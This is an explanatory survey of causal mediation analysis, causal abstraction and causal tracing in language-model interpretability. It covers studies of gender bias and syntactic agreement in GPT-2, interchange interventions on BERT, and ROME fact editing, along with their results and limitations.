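# Causal mediation and causal abstraction in language model interpretability, 2020 to 2023

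## Causal mediation analysis and gender bias in GPT-2, 2020

Causal mediation analysis and causal abstraction are two methods for testing explanations of how a neural network produces its output. Both rely on interventions, in which a researcher overwrites some of the numbers the network computes between input and output, lets the rest of the computation run, and records how the output changes. Mediation analysis, which researchers in natural language processing adopted from statistics and epidemiology in 2020, measures how much of an effect passes through one part of the network. Causal abstraction, which developed alongside it, tests whether the network carries out an algorithm that researchers specified in advance.

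Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and most language models since. A transformer language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the token's embedding, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector at every position in the text, called the hidden state or activation. Here "neuron" means any single entry in such a vector, as it does in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024).

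Each layer has two main kinds of component, attention heads and a feed-forward part, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then combines information from them according to those weights. The MLP transforms each position separately. Both add their results to the hidden state. GPT-2 small, the model used in many of the experiments below, has 12 layers of 12 heads, 144 in total, and 768 numbers in each hidden state.

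### From probing to intervention

By the end of the 2010s, probing classifiers were a popular way to study the internals of language models. A researcher collects hidden states for many sentences, trains a small separate classifier to predict some property from them, such as whether the subject is plural, and takes success as a sign that the states encode the property. But success shows only a correlation. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues pointed out in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020) that a state may hold information by coincidence, or because of a shared cause, while nothing later in the network uses it. It is also hard to separate what the classifier learned in training from what the network already encoded. Behavioural tests have the opposite limitation, since they show which answers a model gives without examining its internal parts.

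Interventions connect the two. If later layers ignore a piece of information, overwriting it leaves the output where it was.

Networks are also unusually well suited to causal experiments. The same patient cannot both take a drug and not take it, so a medical trial has to compare groups of different people. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. A trained network can process the same sentence any number of times, with and without a given change. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, the longer article that followed their conference paper, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) stress that the problem therefore does not arise. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published with the conference paper, one reviewer had complained of unstated assumptions, such as the absence of hidden common causes. Mediation studies need those assumptions to infer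 an outcome that nobody observed, but here the researchers can observe every outcome.

### Direct and indirect effects

The quantities themselves come from Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a conference paper of 2001. Pearl's running example is a drug that treats a disease and gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which may act on the disease itself or change how well the drug works. The total effect of the drug is the difference in recovery between taking it and not taking it, aspirin habits included. Aspirin is the mediator, and Pearl defines two further effects around it:

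- The natural direct effect: give the drug, but hold each patient's aspirin at the amount that he or she would have taken without the drug. In symbols, E[Y(x, Z(x*))] − E[Y(x*)], where Y is recovery, Z the aspirin intake, x treatment, x* no treatment and E an average over patients.
- The natural indirect effect: withhold the drug, but give each patient as much aspirin as he or she would have taken with it. In symbols, E[Y(x*, Z(x))] − E[Y(x*)].

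The word "natural" distinguishes these effects from a controlled effect, for which the experimenter gives everybody the same dose of aspirin. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Pearl adopted his definition of the natural direct effect from Robins and Greenland, who had published it in 1992 as the "pure" direct effect.

Pearl acknowledges that measuring either effect in people would require testing the same patients twice. In a network, researchers can record a state in one run and overwrite it in another.

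The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug that works only with aspirin. The direct effect is zero because the drug does nothing without aspirin. If aspirin alone also does nothing, the indirect effect is zero too, even though the treatment works.

### "The nurse said that"

Vig and colleagues treat an edit to the text as the drug and a neuron or attention head as the aspirin. Their example prompt is "The nurse said that". They measure bias as y, the probability of the anti-stereotypical pronoun divided by the probability of the stereotypical one. A value of 1 would mean the two pronouns are equally likely.

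After this prompt, GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, so y is 3.1 / 22.4, or about 0.14. When the researchers change "nurse" to "man", "he" rises to 31.5% and "she" falls to 2.4%, so y becomes about 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change in y, 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6 with these rounded ratios.

To split this up, let y(a, b) stand for the bias ratio when the model reads sentence a while the mediator holds the state that it has on sentence b. Then, averaged over all prompts:

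- total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1
- natural direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1
- natural indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

To measure the direct effect, the researchers change the text but hold the mediator at its "nurse" state. To measure the indirect effect, they keep the original text and replace only the mediator's state with the one recorded on "man", then let everything downstream recompute. This second intervention locates an effect inside the model. The causal abstraction literature calls the same operation an interchange intervention, and the causal tracing of facts, from 2022 on, is a variant of it.

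### What the experiments found

The study covered five sizes of GPT-2, with a randomly initialised copy of GPT-2 small as a control. For the neuron experiments, the researchers combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions to make 2,873 prompts, and replaced neuron activations at the position of the profession word. Each prompt edit went against the profession's gender stereotype, so "doctor" became "woman".

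To study attention heads, the researchers adapted WinoBias and Winogender, two existing test sets for pronoun resolution. A typical prompt is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" implies that "she" is the farmer. The measure y compares these two continuations. Here the researchers changed "she" to "he" in the prompt and replaced a head's attention weights.

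The total effects in Vig and colleagues' longer article were as follows.

| Model | Parameters | Winobias | Winogender | Professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 117M | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 distilled | 82M | 0.12 | 0.08 | 130.9 |
| GPT-2 small | 117M | 0.25 | 0.10 | 112.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345M | 0.77 | 0.32 | 115.9 |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 0.75 | 0.36 | 96.9 |
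| GPT-2 xl | 1,558M | 1.05 | 0.34 | 225.2 |

Models with random weights show almost no effect, so the bias comes from training. Larger models mostly show more bias on the two pronoun sets, while on the professions set only the largest model shows clearly more. The pronoun figures come from filtered data. The researchers removed sentences with a negative total effect, then the weakest quarter of the remainder. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 Winobias sentences and roughly doubled the total effect, from 0.115 to 0.249. The findings about heads below therefore describe sentences on which the model shows the stereotype.

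The conference paper's main finding was that the indirect effect is sparse. Changing ten attention heads was enough to match the effect of changing all 144. The researchers chose the heads greedily, adding at each step the one that most increased the joint indirect effect. The first six came from layers 4 and 5, in the middle of the model. Many of the other 134 heads reduce the effect, so the total for all 144 is a net figure.

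Some of the strongest heads seem to have different roles. In the farmer example, head 10 of layer 5 attends to the stereotypical candidate, head 8 of layer 5 attends to the words just after that candidate, and head 6 of layer 4 attends to the other candidate.

The effect was distributed differently across neurons. Replacing about 4% of them had the same effect as replacing all of them, and most of these were in the embedding and the first layer. This concentration in the early layers is partly a result of the set-up. Replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" with that of "man" is equivalent to replacing the word, so the embedding layer as a whole must carry the full effect, whereas by the later layers attention has already copied information to other positions. The sparsity of the effect within those early layers is more informative.

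### Whether the effects add up

The conference paper also reports, for the ten heads with the largest indirect effects, that direct and indirect effects sum to roughly the total. Its authors found this surprising in so non-linear a model. Their longer article extends the check to all heads at once, a harder test, because together the heads carry more than half of the effect in every size but the distilled one. It also gives the condition under which the sum is exact:

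y(man, man) − y(man, nurse) = y(nurse, man) − y(nurse, nurse)

Dividing by y(nurse, nurse) and rearranging yields total = direct + indirect. For this to hold, replacing the mediator's state must shift the ratio by the same amount whichever sentence the model is reading. This condition fails for Pearl's patient, because aspirin helps only those who also take the drug. Vig and colleagues computed both sides for every head on every Winobias sentence, with "she" and "he" in place of the nouns. A straight line fitted to the points had a slope of 1.04, an intercept of zero and an R² of 0.78. Additivity is therefore a good description on average, though single cases scatter a fair amount. The check is uninformative for neurons, because once all the neurons at the profession word hold their "man" states, the edit has no other route to the output, and the indirect effect equals the total by definition.

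Only the longer article examines whether components interact. Heads mostly did not, as the sum of their separate indirect effects came within about 11% of the joint effect in every model. The gap was far larger for neurons. In GPT-2 small, their separate effects summed to 4.0, while their joint effect was 112.3. Vig and colleagues call this synergy, but the choice of measure probably accounts for some of it, because ratios multiply. If two neurons each triple y independently, their separate effects are 2 and 2, but their joint effect is 8. With thousands of neurons, the gap can grow very large even if they don't interact.

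### Limits of the 2020 design

The ratio y has no upper bound, so it becomes very large when the model gives the stereotypical pronoun a probability near zero, and a few prompts can dominate an average. Vig and colleagues reran selected analyses with three other measures, including a plain difference between normalised probabilities, and saw the same broad patterns, though with less absolute sparsity. These checks support the findings about where the effects are more than those about how large they are.

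The study treats gender as binary, as the researchers acknowledge. They also tried "person" as the replacement noun and "they" as the pronoun, and found a much smaller effect spread over nearly all layers. But "they" can also be a plural that refers to other people, and the model's probabilities do not separate the two readings. A later study, *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026), uses feminine, masculine and neutral categories, with 8,600 sentences for each.

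The third limit is that the method mostly tests components one at a time. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the effects of pairs and larger groups matter, and that there are far too many groups to try. The researchers' greedy search partly addressed this, but it was practical only for the 144 heads. It was too slow for neurons, which they ranked by individual effect. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced components two at a time in GPT-2 small, using the same kinds of bias data. Pairs of heads, and pairs of MLP layers, often had joint effects well above or below the sum of their separate ones. This is in tension with the finding that heads act independently, although deviations in both directions could cancel in a total over all heads. To search larger groups, Yan, Wei and colleagues allowed each component to be partly replaced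 and used gradient descent to find a good subset. On GPT-2 medium, this ran 229 times faster than greedy search and came close to the same result. They had to transform the bias ratio first, because the unbounded ratio destabilised the gradients.

### Subject-verb agreement

In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues applied the method to subject-verb agreement. They wanted to know which neurons make a model prefer "the athlete confuses" to "the athlete confuse", and whether the same neurons do so in harder sentences. They used six sentence structures with 300 prompts each. In two, the verb directly follows its subject. In the other four, the subject and verb are separated by one adverb, two adverbs, a prepositional phrase ("the mother behind the cars approves") or a relative clause. The edit switches the subject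 between singular and plural, and y is the probability of the verb form that was wrong for the original subject divided by the probability of the form that was right.

Total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject and verb were adjacent. The values are this large because the measure multiplies two preferences, so a model that favours the correct verb form by 50 to 1 for both the singular and the plural subject scores 2,499. Larger models did not have larger effects, contrary to what the researchers expected.

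Finlayson and colleagues' main finding is that the indirect effects of single neurons in GPT-2 varied across layers in two different ways, depending on whether the subject and verb were adjacent. When they were adjacent, the effects kept rising towards the last layers. When anything separated them, even one adverb, the effects peaked at the embedding layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues infer that there are two distinct mechanisms for agreement. Transformer-XL, another language model, showed the same split, while a third, XLNet, had the same pattern in both cases.

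The evidence may not fully support this inference. If the replaced neurons were at the subject's position, as they were at the profession word in the gender study, part of the contrast follows from the architecture. A subject that directly precedes the verb is the last token of the prompt, and the model computes its prediction from the top-layer state at that position. A subject further back can influence the verb only through attention, which must carry the information to the last position no later than the final layer.

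The researchers also compared the top 5% of neurons across structures and found more overlap between syntactically similar structures, though the layer they show for each model is the one that best fits the expected pattern. Attention heads showed no consistent pattern.

### From diagnosis to repair

The 2020 paper suggested that mediation analysis could help evaluate and design debiasing methods. Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, used it to evaluate existing methods by examining what they alter inside a model. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, tried using it to design a method. They ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by indirect effect on an enlarged set of profession prompts, then retrained only the top ten on text with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns.

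Retraining the heads chosen by mediation analysis improved the model by 3.5% on CrowS-Pairs, a general test of stereotyping, while retraining ten random heads had no effect. On Winobias the gain was small and not statistically significant, and retraining the whole model did better. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, worsened by about 17%, compared with 44% for the fully retrained model. It worsened just as much with the random heads, so the smaller increase came from retraining few components. Mediation analysis helped only on CrowS-Pairs.

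The ten heads were also mostly in the last layers, whereas the 2020 study had pointed to the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues suspect that the data explains the difference, since they used professions and the earlier head experiments used pronoun resolution. They also replaced a head's output at the last position of the prompt, whereas Vig and colleagues replaced its attention weights. Work on other models has not settled the matter. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) set heads in Llama-7B to zero one by one and found the important ones spread across all layers, but *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites research that places biased heads in the last third of GPT-J and Llama. Where a study locates gender bias seems to depend on the sentences it uses, what exactly the researcher overwrites, and what replaces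 it.

None of this slowed the method's adoption. Mueller and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with popularising causal work on model components, and the version of their survey published in *Computational Linguistics* in 2026 uses mediation analysis to frame all of mechanistic interpretability in language processing. Correcting bias has remained harder than locating it. *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) diagnoses gender bias layer by layer in models that handle images as well as text. It includes an experiment in acting on the diagnosis, and concludes that the link between diagnosis and repair is "not straightforward".

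## Testing and training networks against an algorithm, 2020 to 2022

An indirect effect measures how strongly a component influences the output, but not what the component computes or how later layers use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates what a single score can leave out with a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One neuron holds 3 + 4 and another holds 5 + 2. Integrated gradients, a common method for scoring a neuron's contribution to the output, gives both neurons a score of 7, although they add different inputs.

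Testing whether this network adds in pairs requires another method, in which a researcher writes down the algorithm and then checks whether parts of the network behave like the algorithm's variables. Between 2020 and 2022, a group based mainly at Stanford developed such a method by combining a theory of when one causal model simplifies another with the state-swapping experiment that Vig and colleagues had used to measure indirect effects.

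### Constructive abstraction

The theory comes from Beckers and Halpern's *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018). They define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from other variables. Computer programs and neural networks both fit this description.

One of their examples is a vote with 99 voters and two advertisements that may sway them. A simpler model divides the voters into three groups of 33, with the members of each group responding to the advertisements in the same way, and records only each group's total and which side won. Airing an advertisement in the detailed model and then adding up each group's votes gives the same totals as airing it in the simpler one. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to fixing that group's total, but the simpler model has no equivalent of fixing one voter's choice.

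The simple model is a constructive abstraction of the detailed one if three conditions hold:

- Each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables, and no two clusters overlap. Some low-level variables may belong to no cluster.
- A fixed rule translates the values in each cluster into a value of the high-level variable.
- Every intervention on the high-level variables has a counterpart on the clusters, and matching interventions always have matching effects.

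Beckers and Halpern wanted a stricter definition because an earlier one let unrelated models count as abstractions of each other if few enough interventions were permitted. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out a unified theory for interpretability, builds on their definition, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls it "perhaps the paradigmatic" notion in the field.

In interpretability the detailed model is the network, the simple one is an algorithm, and a cluster is a set of neurons, often a whole hidden state. Take an algorithm A with one intermediate variable V, and a network N with a place L that might hold it. The condition becomes:

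A(b, V ← s) = N(b, L ← s), for every base input b and source input s

On the left, the algorithm runs on b, but V takes the value it has on s. On the right, an interchange intervention replaces the network's state at L with the state from its run on s. The left side is the new part, because it gives a specific correct answer for every swap.

### The first swaps, on negation

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the term "interchange intervention" in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They studied natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis). They wrote 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one word. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" entails "The three children are not holding flowers", but without "not", the second sentence entails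 the first.

A short algorithm labels every pair correctly. It finds the relation between the two words that differ, stores it in a variable called *lexrel*, and reverses the relation if the sentences contain "not".

The researchers looked for this variable in BERT, a transformer trained to fill in missing words. After standard training on inference, BERT scored 94.4% on pairs without negation and 2.2% on pairs with negation, so it was treating both kinds alike. Further training on negated pairs raised its score on them to 90%, tested on words that this training had not covered. If the retrained BERT keeps *lexrel* in a hidden state, replacing that state with one from a pair with the opposite relation should flip the answer, and replacing it with one from a pair with the same relation should not change it.

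The researchers picked the most promising of 36 candidate places, a layer-3 state at the changed word in the hypothesis, and ran about 7 million swaps there, one for every ordered pair of examples. The match was imperfect, so they searched for groups of examples within which every swap agreed with the algorithm, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37. If swaps had random effects, even one group larger than 20 would be extremely unlikely. But the largest group covers less than 4% of the data and only 13 of its 69 more specific words. They concluded that BERT "at least partially embeds" the algorithm, and conceded that their method was "not yet formally grounded".

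### Hypothesis, alignment, test

The 2021 paper supplied that grounding by tying the swaps to Beckers and Halpern's definition. It sets out three steps, with a network that adds three digits x, y and z as the example:

1. State a hypothesis as an algorithm. Here the algorithm adds x and y, stores the result in a variable S, then adds z.
2. Search for an alignment, a map from the algorithm's variables to places in the network. The inputs and the output have obvious places, but S could be in any of many hidden states, and each candidate is a separate hypothesis.
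3. Test each candidate with interchange interventions.

If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the normal output on the base is 6. When S takes its value from the source, the algorithm returns 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, so the network should also output 12 when its state at the place hypothesised to hold S comes from the source run. An output of 6 would suggest that the state has no influence, 9 that it carries only x, and 15 that it carries the sum of all three digits. One match could be luck, so the outputs have to match for all pairs of inputs, and the place thought to hold z has to pass the same test.

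A probing classifier cannot replace the third step. Geiger and colleagues construct an adding network in which one neuron holds x + y exactly but has an output weight of zero, while a different neuron sums all three digits and produces the answer. A probe would recover x + y perfectly from the first neuron, even though swapping that neuron's value would leave the output at 6.

### Sentences with several quantifiers

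They then applied the three steps to MQNLI, a synthetic inference dataset whose sentences combine quantifiers, negation and modifiers. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The algorithm that generated the labels works up a tree, comparing corresponding words, then phrases, then the whole sentences.

On the hardest version of the task, BERT scored 88.5% on test examples, compared with 46.3% for a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word in both directions. The previous best score was 80.2%, from a network built with the same structure as the tree. A natural guess was that BERT had learned something like the tree on its own.

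The researchers tested this one node at a time, using a reduced algorithm with a single intermediate variable for each hypothesis, such as the relation between the two object noun phrases ("stale bread" and "bread"). For each hypothesis, they took 1,000 examples that the network labelled correctly and tested all one million ordered pairs of them at every candidate location.

To score a place, the researchers linked two examples if the swaps in both directions gave the algorithm's answer, then looked for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other. Within such a group, the reduced algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. A place that doesn't affect the network's output could still score well on examples that share the same value, because those swaps should not change the answer. They therefore required the group to include at least one swap that changes the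 algorithm's answer. This requirement is weak, because the other swaps in the group may still be ones that should change nothing.

BERT partially passed the test. For almost every node, the reduced algorithm held on a substantial group of examples, while the groups for the BiLSTM were much smaller. For the object noun phrases, the best place was a layer-4 state at the adjective in the premise. Probes found the relation between the noun phrases at nearly every place examined, but swaps succeeded at only a few.

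BERT's training data makes the result less surprising. For each full sentence pair, the researchers had also included labelled pairs of its subphrases, one for every intermediate relation in the tree. Without these, BERT's test accuracy fell to 54.5%. Training had therefore already taught BERT to output the relations that the researchers later found inside it using swaps, but not where to store them or how to use them to judge a whole sentence.

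### Interchange intervention accuracy

In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) replaced the largest-group score with a simpler one, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). IIA is the share of interchange interventions for which the network's output matches the algorithm's. An IIA of 100% over all pairs of inputs means the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. For large input sets, researchers estimate IIA from a random sample of pairs.

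Their smallest example is a network that computes AND. The algorithm copies its two inputs into variables V1 and V2 and returns True if both are True. The network codes True as 1 and False as 0, and has two hidden neurons:

- neuron 1 = 0.45 × first input + 0.05 × second input
- neuron 2 = 0.05 × first input + 0.5 × second input
- output = True if neuron 1 + neuron 2 − 1 is above zero

The neurons sum to 1.05 when both inputs are True and to at most 0.55 otherwise, so the network is right on all four inputs. Suppose the base is (False, True), the source is (True, False), and neuron 1 is replaced. In the algorithm, V1 becomes True and V2 is already True, so the answer is True, but the network computes 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so its answer is False. Each neuron's value includes a small contribution from the other neuron's input, and the sum exceeds the threshold only when both contributions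 are present. Across 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two neurons, six of the 32 swaps fail, for an IIA of 81.25%.

Whether this is a defect is debatable. No input puts 0.45 in neuron 1 and 0.5 in neuron 2 at the same time, so the failed swap tests the network in a state it never reaches without intervention.

### Interchange intervention training

The same paper turns the test into a way of training. Interchange intervention training (IIT) works as follows:

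1. Choose an algorithm, and decide in advance which part of the network should hold its variable V.
2. Draw a base input and a source input.
3. Run the algorithm on the source and record V. Run it on the base with V set to that value. The result is the training target.
4. Run the network on the source and record the state at the chosen place. Run it on the base with that state swapped in. The result is the prediction.
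5. Measure the error and adjust the weights to reduce it.

Step 5 adjusts the weights using gradients, which are computed backwards from the output and measure how each weight contributed to the error. The prediction depends on the source input through the swapped state and on the base input through everything else, so the gradient splits at the swap, with one branch running back through the source run and the other through the base run. Weights below the swap took part in both runs, so they receive two updates. The source branch trains them to write V into the chosen place, and the base branch trains them to keep the other information that the answer needs available outside it.

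A single update on a failing swap raised the AND network's two main weights to about 0.50 and 0.55, after which the network no longer needed the traces. All 32 swaps then succeeded, and the four ordinary answers stayed correct.

A larger experiment used MNIST-PVR, a puzzle with four handwritten digits in a grid. The top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer: 0 to 3 means top right, 4 to 6 bottom left, and 7 to 9 bottom right. The training set omits some digits from some positions (1, 2 and 3 never appear at the top right, for example), and the test checks whether an image network can answer correctly when they appear there. The comparison methods were data augmentation, which makes new training images by moving quadrants between grids, and multi-task training, which also trains the network so that a simple classifier can read each digit from the matching hidden states.

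| Training method | Correct test answers | Test IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Multi-task | 0.0% | 20.5% |
| Data augmentation | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| IIT | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| IIT with multi-task | 96.0% | 96.6% |
| IIT without swaps between quadrants | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The last row shows where much of the gain comes from. In the main version of IIT, the researchers also swapped states between quadrants, so that the state for a 2 at the bottom left could replace the state for the digit at the top right. These swaps supply combinations that the training images lack, and IIT fails without them. They rely on the researchers' knowledge that a digit means the same wherever it appears. Data augmentation uses the same knowledge, so the fair comparison is between IIT at 93.9% and data augmentation at 90.9%, a modest advantage for IIT.

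On ReaSCAN, a harder task in which a network turns commands into moves on a grid, IIT with multi-task training had the highest accuracy on all four tests of generalisation. But its accuracy was only 14.7% when the target lay in a direction not seen in training, and 25.8% when the answer needed more moves than any training example.

On MQNLI, the researchers dropped the labelled subphrases and used IIT to train BERT to represent one relation, between phrases such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread", at the verb of the first sentence. When they chose layer 6 or later, both accuracy and IIA were close to 100%. Data augmentation also gave near-perfect accuracy but very low IIA, so a network can evidently master the task without representing the relation at that location. The low score does not rule out the relation being represented elsewhere, since the researchers chose the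 location and data augmentation does not encourage a network to use it.

*Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) uses swaps to learn a map that picks out a chosen feature in a language model's hidden states, rather than to train the model's own weights.

### How far a match supports the algorithm

A high IIA supports the algorithm only for the kinds of input and swap used to measure it. In the MNIST-PVR results, the network's IIA after standard training was 88.8% on training data but 20.6% on test data. From the training figure alone, one would have wrongly concluded that the network had learned a general procedure. The MQNLI tests examined one variable at a time, so success at several nodes does not establish that BERT connects them in the way the tree does.

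The researcher also has to supply the algorithm. The method can reject a candidate or rank several, but it cannot propose one, so researchers may miss a better one. An incomplete match does not by itself rule out an algorithm, since high-level models in science are generally only approximate abstractions, as *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) argues. But the algorithm doesn't explain what the network does in the remaining cases. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) addresses this by combining several simple algorithms and choosing among them according to the input. On two toy tasks, the combination described a retrained GPT-2 small more accurately than a single algorithm did.

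With IIT, researchers can train a chosen structure into a network, which is useful for building interpretable systems. This is not evidence that ordinary training produces such structures, which is what the 2021 experiments on BERT tested.

### Abstraction as an account of implementation

These experiments raise an older philosophical question about what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that naive answers are trivial, because if any mapping from physical states to computational states is enough, far too many systems implement far too many computations. David Chalmers replied that the causal relations among a system's parts must also match those in the computation.

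Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make that reply precise. On their account, a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the system after a "translation", a reversible redescription of the system's variables. They allow translation because trained networks usually spread information over many neurons, so single neurons, or sets of them, rarely correspond to an algorithm's variables. Distributed alignment search, introduced in 2023, automates the search for suitable translations.

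The AND network's neurons mix the two inputs, but a linear recombination of the neurons' values recovers each input exactly, and swaps on the recombined values all succeed. If linear translations are allowed, the network with an IIA of 81.25% already implemented the algorithm before any retraining.

The triviality problem returns if any translation is allowed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, any network that solves a task then counts as implementing any algorithm for that task. Geiger and colleagues accept this result and keep their definition. They argue that even a contrived translation specifies which operations on the network would produce which outcomes, and that an account of causal explanation based on interventions requires nothing more.

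They argue, however, that some true claims of implementation do not explain much. Their example is a child who can tell whether a pair of shapes and a pair of faces show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. If the child has learned a general algorithm, the skill should carry over to a pair of arrows. A translation contrived to fit the cases already observed gives no reason to expect that.

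If a network fails on one input, an algorithm that includes the failure fits the network better than the same algorithm without it. Preferring the algorithm without the failure therefore requires a reason other than fit, such as simplicity or better predictions.

This defence keeps the definition, but it makes "the network implements this algorithm" a weak claim until someone specifies which translations count and tests the algorithm on new cases. Geiger and colleagues cite one encouraging result of that kind. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that variables located with linear translations helped to predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task.

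## Causal tracing of facts and the spread of activation patching, 2022 to 2024

Researchers can apply mediation analysis to a single fact as well as to a bias. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used it to look for the place where GPT-2 XL retrieves the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. They then edited the model's weights at such places to change its answers. Their version of the method, causal tracing, helped bring state-swapping into mechanistic interpretability, where most researchers call it activation patching. Mechanistic interpretability aims to reverse-engineer the algorithms that networks learn.

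### Three runs on one prompt

Causal tracing runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. The model loses track of which building the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
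3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one hidden state from the clean run, at one layer and one position. Everything downstream recomputes.

If P, P\* and P\*(h) are the probabilities of "Seattle" in the three runs, where h is the restored state, then:

- total effect = P − P\*
- indirect effect of h = P\*(h) − P\*

This is an interchange intervention with the noisy prompt as base and the clean prompt as source. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Noise lowers the model's probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, a total effect of 92.2 percentage points.

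Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and found a total effect of 18.6 points. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half. States in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model computes its prediction there.

They then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs, in windows of neighbouring layers. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLPs and 1.6 for attention. They also restored a clean hidden state while freezing the MLP outputs at that position at their corrupted values. This removed the effect of restoring states in the lowest layers but preserved most of the effect in higher layers. Freezing attention did not produce this difference between layers.

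Meng and colleagues inferred from this that MLPs in the middle layers recognise the subject and add the model's stored information about it to the hidden state at the subject's last token, and that attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact.

### Editing as a test of location

To test the hypothesis, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which overwrites a fact in one MLP layer. An MLP has two weight matrices, and ROME treats the second, W, as a memory that returns a value vector for each key vector. To move the Space Needle to Paris, it works as follows:

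1. Record the key k that the MLP computes at the subject's last token, averaged over a set of random prefixes.
2. Use gradient descent to find a value v that makes the model answer "Paris" when v replaces the MLP's output at that token.
3. Replace W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The matrix C summarises the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and the vector Λ is chosen so that the new matrix returns v for k.

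The added matrix is one column times one row, hence "rank-one", and the formula disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 edits, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time and was competitive with earlier editing methods. On a harder set of false statements, its edits carried over to paraphrases without changing the answers for similar subjects, while the other methods did not do both. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that middle MLP layers can store facts.

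But an edit that succeeds at the traced layer might also have succeeded at other layers. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, using ROME at nine layers. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of the edit there, measured by how much the edit raised the probability of a new, false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

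ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Much of the variance explained by the choice of layer therefore probably comes from the failure at the last layer, and there was little other variation for tracing to predict. This near-uniform success is also a problem for the original argument, because if an edit also works at layer 21 or 25, its success at layer 6 cannot show that the model stored the fact there. Tracing placed many of the facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and its successor MEMIT edit, but edits within that range still changed them. The finding held for other editing methods, models and datasets.

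Hase and colleagues also tried to bring editing closer to tracing. In one variant, the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject, as restoring a clean state does. Tracing results predicted the success of these edits to some extent, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

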